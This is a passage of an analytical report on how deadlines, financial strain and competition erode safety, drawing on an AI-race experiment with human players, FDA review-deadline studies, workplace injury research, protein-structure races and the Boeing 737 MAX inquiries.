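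In these experiments, the replacement does exactly the harm that the person who refuses would have done. In industry, a rival may be slower or more careful, or may also refuse, so the prediction that "someone else will" may be wrong. AI companies use a version of this argument to justify staying at the front of the field. Bartling and Özdemir's result suggests that the excuse will be most tempting in a new field, where engineers have not yet agreed on how much testing is enough.

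### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han came closest to staging the races that modellers describe, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and analysed the choices of 338. The average age was 28, and 44 per cent came from South Africa. Each participant received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 based on the results.

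Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did, and a unit was worth 2p. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied.

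Only the winner of a race risked a "setback", the loss of all earnings from that race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

From these rules we can work out what two players could each expect if both always made the same choice, and compare it with what participants did after the first round:

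| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the two higher levels, both players would have done far better by staying safe. But each had a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win outright. Even under the 90 per cent maximum, that player could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

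Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely under a maximum risk of 90 per cent than under 60 per cent, but the difference in behaviour was close to zero, at 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's appetite for risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. To measure that appetite, they asked participants to choose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but the choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

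The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the early results. Participants chose Unsafe more often in this version, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption reverses this result, but the averages are clear.) However, 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two versions. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and risk preference. It may have come from the lower risk or from the different mix of participants.

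The evidence for the main finding, that players who fall behind take more risks, is considerably weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and missed it (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders taking more risk. The results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to lead.

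There is better evidence that players copied their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. It found a smaller effect, just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this too became uncertain in the fullest analysis.

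Every participant in the experiment had a rival, and no group played alone for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore could not measure whether competition made people less safe, and they acknowledge that they held competition constant. The experiment is also too recent for anyone to have replicated it.

### Lucky escapes

In the AI race, players could see their risk on the screen. Designers often have to judge it from experience, which may include near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. People could take a near miss as a warning or as evidence that the system is safe.

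Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure partly by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. People therefore judge a risky decision more favourably when luck prevents a failure.

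They then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one task, students ran the daily operations of a simulated rover for payoffs that depended on the game, and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not, and felt the risk was lower.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a part has either a 10 or a 40 per cent chance of failing on each trip, and consider both equally likely. Their estimate starts at 25 per cent. It should fall to 22 per cent after one safe trip and to about 17 after three. But if they already know that the chance is 25 per cent, a safe trip should not change their estimate. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of learning was not the main reason people felt safer after a near miss. People did not necessarily lower the probability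 of failure they had calculated.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended the work to hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as one that almost did. This provides some replication, but not an independent one, because the same researchers ran both studies.

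None of this requires a deadline or a competitor, but it suggests how the normalisation of deviance could begin once a deadline has led to a first shortcut. If nothing goes wrong, the manager who approved the shortcut looks competent, and the next shortcut feels safer.

Pressure may also affect whether people notice a near miss. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and his colleagues studied NASA's records of anomalies between 1989 and 2010. They found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, according to *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News. The study covers real decisions by professionals, but nobody assigned the leaders' priorities at random. A recent accident, for example, could have made leaders stress safety and staff look harder for problems.

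### How far this applies to professional engineers

Most participants in these experiments were students or people earning a few pounds online. An engineer has training, colleagues who check the work, and perhaps a licence to lose, but also a salary, a manager, and a product she may have spent two years on. These differences could make her more or less careful than a student, and the experiments provide little evidence as to which.

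Small stakes are also ambiguous. In the AI race, choosing Safe cost less than 3p in that round, and the prize was worth £2. Someone who takes risks for £2 may take more for a promotion, or may play recklessly only because it is a game and never behave that way with a real brake. Role-play is ambiguous in much the same way. Armstrong defended it by reviewing 13 studies that compared role-players with people in ordinary experiments, only two of which found substantial differences. He also pointed out that most of his boards made the same choice as Upjohn. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had based the case on Upjohn's decision and written the company's tactics into the president's instructions.

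The few comparisons with professionals do not suggest that they are immune to these effects. NASA staff, like students, gave the lucky manager about as much credit as the successful one. In the Panalba role-play, 73 per cent of groups from advanced management courses, whose members were mostly over 30, fought the ban, compared with 81 per cent of younger groups, though the difference could be due to chance. Armstrong also cites a field experiment in which an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered an unauthorised medicine at twice the dose on the label. Of these nurses, 95 per cent gave the medicine, which was a placebo. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 94 per cent said they would refuse. The sample is small and the pressure came from authority, not from a schedule, but the result is a reason to distrust professionals' predictions about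 their own behaviour.

Experiments can therefore show that a kind of pressure can change a decision, and in which direction, but not how often it does so in a design office. A more direct test would give several hundred working engineers the brake firm's test log, with its one late response in forty runs, and tell a random half of them about the penalty clause. The experimenters would count how many in each half asked for the nine days of repeat tests. The engineers would still know that no train would use the brake, so even a clear difference would only roughly indicate the size of the effect at work.

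## Statistical studies of deadlines, finances and competition

Researchers can use decades of records from drug regulators, airlines and factories to check whether harm followed when pressure rose. Because that pressure was not randomly assigned, the strength of a study's evidence depends mostly on which firms or products it uses for comparison.

### The drug-review clock

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and from the 1970s to the 1990s critics complained that the agency took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA accepted time limits. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) sets out the terms. By 1997 the agency had to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months. For priority applications,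 which cover drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, the limit was six months. A second law in 1997 shortened the standard limit to 10 months, taking full effect by 2002. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the fees. By 2008 these paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

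This pressure falls on the reviewers who check a drug rather than on the people who develop it. A decision on the last day of the twelfth month counts as on time and a decision the next day counts as late, but a decision three months late counts no worse than one a day late. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to finish in the eleventh or twelfth month and much less reason to hurry in the thirteenth. They can meet the target by either approving or rejecting the drug.

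Drug approvals bunched before the FDA's review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs, their measure of the monthly approval rate rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved with the deadline. Under the 12-month limit, the measure was 0.4 in the tenth month and 11.7 in the twelfth. Under the 10-month limit, it was 7.8 in the tenth and 3.8 in the twelfth. The difficulty of the drugs cannot easily explain why the peak shifted by two months when Congress changed the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

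It is much harder to show that the decisions got worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They counted later withdrawals, safety alerts and "black-box" warnings, the strongest kind on an American drug label. They also counted cases in which the manufacturer stopped selling one form of a drug, such as a particular dose, which may or may not have been for safety reasons. The 2012 paper repeated the comparison with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007.

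The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds of a withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number still on sale. When withdrawals are rare, an odds ratio of 5.5 means a withdrawal was roughly 5.5 times as likely. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets, and those for the 2012 paper are calculated from its standard errors.

| Event after approval | 2008 paper | 2012 paper |
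|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| One form of the drug discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs were withdrawn, so the data are compatible with either a small or a very large increase in withdrawals. The 2012 paper also found about 1.7 times as many safety alerts for drugs approved near the deadline.

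The most obvious rival explanation is that easy drugs finish early, so drugs approved near the deadline would do worse even if nobody had rushed. A drug that resembles ten others may be approved in five months, while one with odd liver readings takes the whole review period. Carpenter and his co-authors adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, and in a further analysis matched near-deadline drugs to similar ones, but none of this accounts for what the reviewers saw in the trial data.

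Drugs approved after the deadline provide a better check, because they were presumably at least as difficult. If difficulty alone explained the problems, these drugs should have the worst records. The 2007 paper reported that drugs approved just before the deadline fared substantially differently from those approved after it or very early. This is probably the best argument that haste caused some of the harm. It isn't conclusive, because a company whose drug misses the deadline may submit new trial results, which would give reviewers better evidence as well as more time.

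Some evidence suggests how haste could do harm. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that the agency rushed to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. Doctors rely on the label to know what dose to give and which patients should not take the drug, so a careless label can make an acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to its committees of outside advisers after the deadlines took effect. Drugs approved close to the deadline seemed even less likely to go to a committee, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

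### The dispute over the data

The FDA immediately rejected the 2008 findings and said it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported. Douglas Throckmorton, one of the agency's deputy directors, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter's team put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently measured approval times differently.

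Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted having left out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA's records had also missed many. He had first reported that 14 per cent of near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others later received a black-box warning or left the market. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others, KFF Health News reported. The corrections narrowed the gap between the two groups from nearly fivefold to threefold.

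Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 3.4 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 8) before any adjustment for the type of drug. If three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group because someone had recorded the wrong approval dates, the odds ratio would drop to about 2. The interval would then include 1, which means no difference, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

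FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the errors and accounting for those explanations, they found that the link between deadlines and safety events was neither robust nor statistically significant. In a separate study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) looked for factors in the review that could have predicted later safety problems. Closeness to the deadline did not predict them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

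The second study covered just over 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market and 30 received a new boxed warning. These small numbers limit what a negative result can show. Suppose 60 of 200 drugs had come close to the deadline and were twice as likely as the others to leave the market. About five of the 11 withdrawals would then fall among the 60, and the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.6 to 7. Because that interval includes 1, the study would not detect the doubling. The 30 warnings allow a better test, but a doubling in their rate would still be barely detectable.

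A third team, Downing and colleagues (2017), got results closer to Carpenter's. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them had a total of 123 safety events. The 52 products approved within 60 days of their deadline, a count given in a BMJ summary, had events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is smaller than the 2008 paper's, but it is a better estimate because the study had more events and its researchers took no part in the original dispute.

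Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. If speed by itself were dangerous, these products should have had the most events. The result fits the rival explanation for Carpenter's finding, that easy drugs get through review quickly. It also fits the idea that harm comes from having to finish a hard review by a fixed date. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has cleanly separated them.

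These studies all share a weakness in how they measure safety. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that withdrawals are rare and may depend on things other than a drug's safety. Warnings depend partly on how closely the FDA monitors drugs. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues point out in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* that a 2007 law expanded the agency's surveillance of drugs already on sale. The same drug might therefore receive more warnings in one decade than in another. Comparing drugs of a similar age reduces this problem.

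### Clearing the desk in December

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined whether regulators hurry when no rule requires it. They found that 15 per cent of American drug approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. The figure was 21 per cent for the European Union, several of its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea combined. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these regulators had a formal quota for the calendar year, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

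Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The European estimate is statistically significant, while the American one falls just short of the usual threshold. Reports rose further in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if a heavier workload led to worse reviews. Drugs taken by more people also generate more reports, but the American result held up after an adjustment for market size. December drugs were no more novel than others.

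Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies had timed their riskiest applications for a month when reviewers were busy, by working out when each American application was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than others, so companies do not seem to have been exploiting the rush. This result also casts slight doubt on the main finding, because a drug due in December should be more likely to get a December decision, and so should show some of the harm from a hasty one. The test may be too weak to detect that harm, since many decisions miss their due date.

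They then estimated the deaths. An average of 77 drugs a year were approved in December in the United States and the EU, and other drugs had about 1,200 adverse reports each. An extra 20 per cent for the December drugs comes to about 18,500 reports. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involved a death, so each year's December approvals would account for roughly 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions took the figure as high as 9,000. These estimates depend on reports that record a suspicion that a drug was to blame, and they leave out patients whom the same drugs helped.

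### Lives gained by faster review

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that consumers and producers gained $14 billion to $31 billion because the 1992 law brought drugs to market sooner. Valuing a year of life at $100,000, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with the harm from drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which they put at no more than about 56,000 life-years, even on extreme assumptions.

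The gain is money converted into years, not a count of patients who survived, and it depends on how much people would pay for a drug and how much of that the manufacturer keeps. The loss covers only drugs that left the market, so it omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Still, the gain is at least 2.5 times the supposed upper limit on the loss, so the omitted harm would have to be large to reverse the conclusion.

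This is consistent with Carpenter's work, because the two teams made different comparisons. Philipson and colleagues compared the whole law with the slower system before it. The law gave the FDA both a deadline and money for more reviewers, and more reviewers can work faster without skipping anything. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved at different times relative to the deadline, and almost all of those drugs benefited from the extra staff.

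An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose the law brings 100 drugs to market a year earlier, and each saves 200 life-years in that year. The gain is 20,000 life-years. Suppose also that the FDA approves 30 of the drugs just before the deadline, and that 15 per cent of these cause serious harm instead of 5 per cent. That makes three extra harmful drugs. If each causes the loss of 2,000 life-years, the total loss is 6,000, and the law still has a net gain of 14,000 life-years.

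Suppose the FDA could hold those 30 drugs for one more month. Patients would lose 500 life-years by waiting, but catching just one of the three harmful drugs in that month would save 2,000. The law does good overall, even though the rush before its deadlines does avoidable harm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that the net benefits of deadlines may still have been positive. Cohen and colleagues suggested a measure similar to the extra month, a second look in January at drugs approved in the December rush.

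Evidence also suggests that a regulator can save time earlier in the process without an apparent loss of safety. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2024) studied an FDA programme that gives developers of promising drugs more advice while they are still running trials. The programme cut the time spent in late-stage development by 23 per cent, and its drugs did not have a worse safety record afterwards. Because serious safety problems are rare, the study could have missed a modest difference, as could the FDA's own negative findings on deadlines. But the programme saved time through closer contact between the regulator and the company, rather than by imposing a deadline for a decision.

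### Profits, debt and injuries

Financial trouble can put pressure on a company, as deadlines can. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profit margins later had more accidents and other safety incidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. Rose compared each airline's safety record with its profits in earlier periods, which matters because a crash can itself wipe out a year's profit. Weak management could still explain both the low profits and the poor safety records, since a carrier that schedules its aircraft badly may also maintain them badly.

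The finding concerns differences between airlines and does not mean that competition made flying more dangerous overall. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares, which brought in new rivals and reduced profits, but the accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft and continued safety regulation may have outweighed any harm from lower profits.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked injury records from American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher when companies carried more debt, and rose after companies lost cash. Like the airline study, these correlations alone do not separate the effects of money from those of management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to how it ran its factories. One was a temporary tax break, under a 2004 law,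 for companies that brought foreign profits home. Injuries fell at companies that received such windfalls.

The injuries are hard to blame on bad management alone, because a tax break cannot make managers more competent. The main remaining doubt is whether injuries were already following a different trend at companies with large foreign profits, perhaps because those companies were moving dangerous work abroad. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value fell substantially as injuries rose. That would mean that cutting safety lost money even for the owners, and that companies did it because they needed cash immediately rather than because it was profitable in the long run.

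Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, studied a pressure closer to a deadline. Stock-market analysts forecast companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop if its profits fall just short. Managers who expect a narrow miss therefore have a reason to raise profits slightly before the year ends. Roughly one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness at work at companies that met or only just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the other companies in the study.

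This finding is persuasive because the comparison group includes both companies that missed the forecast and companies that beat it comfortably. Injuries should have been highest among those that missed if weak companies were simply more dangerous, and among those that beat it comfortably if busy companies were. A peak among companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast points instead to the effort to reach it. Caskey and Ozel also found signs of that effort in heavier workloads and unusual cuts to spending that managers could postpone, such as maintenance or training. But they could not observe which companies had been about to miss. Some may have landed just above the forecast by luck or because analysts had predicted well, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

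The link was weaker where unions were strong, where insurance premiums rose more sharply after injury claims, and where the company did more business with the government. Each of these conditions makes an injury more costly to the firm or gives workers more power to object. Race models that include liability predict this pattern.

Workplace injuries are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for the safety of a design. They happen often enough to study statistically and, unlike many design faults, show up in the same year as the pressure. But factory managers know fairly well which precautions prevent injuries, whereas designers may not know which test will find a fault.

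### Racing to publish a protein

Structural biology, unlike most fields of invention, has good measures of how carefully researchers did their work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, typically by firing X-rays at a crystal and building a model that explains how the rays scatter. Nearly all of them deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of quality. One is resolution, the fineness of the detail. Another is how well the model fits a portion of the X-ray data that the researchers did not use to build it. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure, which shows how long the team took.

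In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test the theory of the same name. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, so each team has to weigh improving its structure against the risk that a rival will publish first. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention it would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, and their structures were finished faster but were of lower quality. Other scientists often had to redo them, and Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

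The important proteins might simply have been harder to work on. Proteins embedded in cell membranes, for example, are valuable drug targets but hard to crystallise. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics centres, whose staff had public funding to solve large numbers of structures and less to gain from publishing first. These researchers faced the same difficult proteins, but the link between a protein's promise and a hasty, poor structure was much weaker in their work. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that competition itself lowers quality. Its main weakness is that the centres also differed in their equipment and methods, and perhaps in which of the promising proteins they took on.

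*Scooped!* (2025), also by Hill and Stein, measured the effect of losing a race in which two teams independently solved the same structure. The losing team was only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, but 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal. It received about 45 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, or about four-fifths as many as the winning team.

In the two-team race model with no information about capabilities, both teams took every precaution once losing was worth at least half as much as winning. By that standard, structural biologists had little reason to rush, but they did. A survey suggests this is partly because they expected being beaten to hurt them considerably more than it does. Some of the damage attributed to competition may therefore come from researchers overestimating how much they lose by finishing second.

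## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations

Official inquiries sometimes document a manager's choice between a deadline and a safety measure, which statistical studies seldom do. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, and two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The most detailed account of how Boeing designed the aircraft is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which congressional staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held about two dozen formal interviews.

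### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing 737 dated from the 1960s. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told staff in January 2011 that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to build a new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

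American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. That spring its head warned Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, according to a *New York Times* account cited by the House Transportation Committee. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet formally approved. Boeing launched that version, the MAX, in August. An industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion.

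Competition clearly changed this decision, but it is less clear that Boeing turned down a safer aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves a modified aircraft mainly by examining what has changed, so the MAX could keep features that the rules no longer allowed on a new design. Every other Boeing airliner line has a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that putting one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

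After the crashes, the US transportation secretary appointed a special committee, which asked experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. They consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the newer rules would have required features such as better crew alerts. Boeing's 787 Dreamliner supports some of the experts' scepticism, since it was a new design and the FAA still grounded it in 2013 after two battery failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had missed the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment and that the FAA had not noticed.

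### A promise to the airlines

Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need time in a flight simulator before flying the MAX. A December 2011 contract obliged Boeing to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

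This objective was one reason Boeing managers rejected at least one safety feature. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer so that pilots or systems can compare it with the measured speed. Boeing had installed one on the 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

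In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that a computer course was enough training, and estimated that it would take pilots about two hours. Boeing gave an award to the technical pilots who helped win that decision. Their head, Mark Forkner, wrote in March 2017 that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. When foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions that year, he argued against the sessions and talked at least one airline out of the idea. In a message that June, he complained that Lion Air might want them.

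By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes and the grounding at nearly $19 billion. Avoiding a rebate of $200 million to $400 million made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 1 or 2 percentage points. Simulator training would also have made the MAX harder to sell, so the break-even point was somewhat higher. The committee's main findings contain no evidence that anyone at Boeing made this comparison.

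### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the older 737 and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down even if the nose was not too high. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser.

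Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly. FAA guidance assumes they will respond to a failure like this within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Engineers repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of sending any of them to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

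In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also drawn up an early concept for a cockpit alert that would tell pilots when MCAS failed, but used a more general alert instead.

A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The following March, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX's general manager, approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed, because the aircraft did not otherwise meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the approval, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from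 the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

After a test flight in June 2016, one employee raised the danger of faulty sensor readings and another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered that he didn't think so, but said a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

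Teal told committee staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. If this is true, he was closer to the managers in Rasmussen's drift model than to the teams in the race models. The managers approve a change that looks small because they cannot see the safety boundary, while the teams knowingly give up safety to save time.

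### The countdown clock and the Renton factory

In 2012, Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from tests that check whether a change to the aircraft's electronics has broken something that worked before. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, set to milestones such as the first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to that schedule.

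The clock is vivid but weak evidence, since nearly every large project has a deadline and some way of displaying it. The cut in testing matters more, though how much more depends on how many hours remained and what the lost hours would have covered.

Boeing did sometimes pause for safety. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it suspended all MAX flights because the engine manufacturer had warned of possible defects in a batch of turbine discs. Boeing sent about 30 engines back for inspection and delivered the first aircraft within a week. A suspect batch of parts is easy to recognise as a danger and takes only a few days to check, whereas by 2016 changing MCAS would have meant reopening a design and perhaps the question of pilot training.

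In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, warned the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, in an email that schedule pressure was harming quality. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. At a meeting five weeks later, he said the military would pause production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to raise output and brought back retired employees to keep the line moving.

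Pierson's warnings are good evidence of pressure in the factory, but they do not explain the first crash. The faulty sensor on that aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted in Indonesia the day before. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed a manufacturing defect for the sensor failure on the Ethiopian aircraft, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

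### The regulator's work inside the company

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees carry out safety approvals on the regulator's behalf. At Boeing, the FAA allowed these employees, called authorised representatives, to decide whether parts of the aircraft met its rules. Regulators around the world use similar arrangements because manufacturers know their products best and regulators have limited staff. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and in 2005 it created a programme that gave companies wider powers.

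The delegation programme was meant to let the FAA concentrate on new or critical features. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. How closely the FAA examined a system depended partly on how Boeing had classified it, so an early misjudgement by Boeing could remove the outside check most likely to catch the error. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety.

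The representatives who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were still Boeing employees. The one at the June 2013 meeting agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and another raised the danger of faulty sensor readings with colleagues in 2016. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though it acknowledged that staying silent did not always break the rules. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

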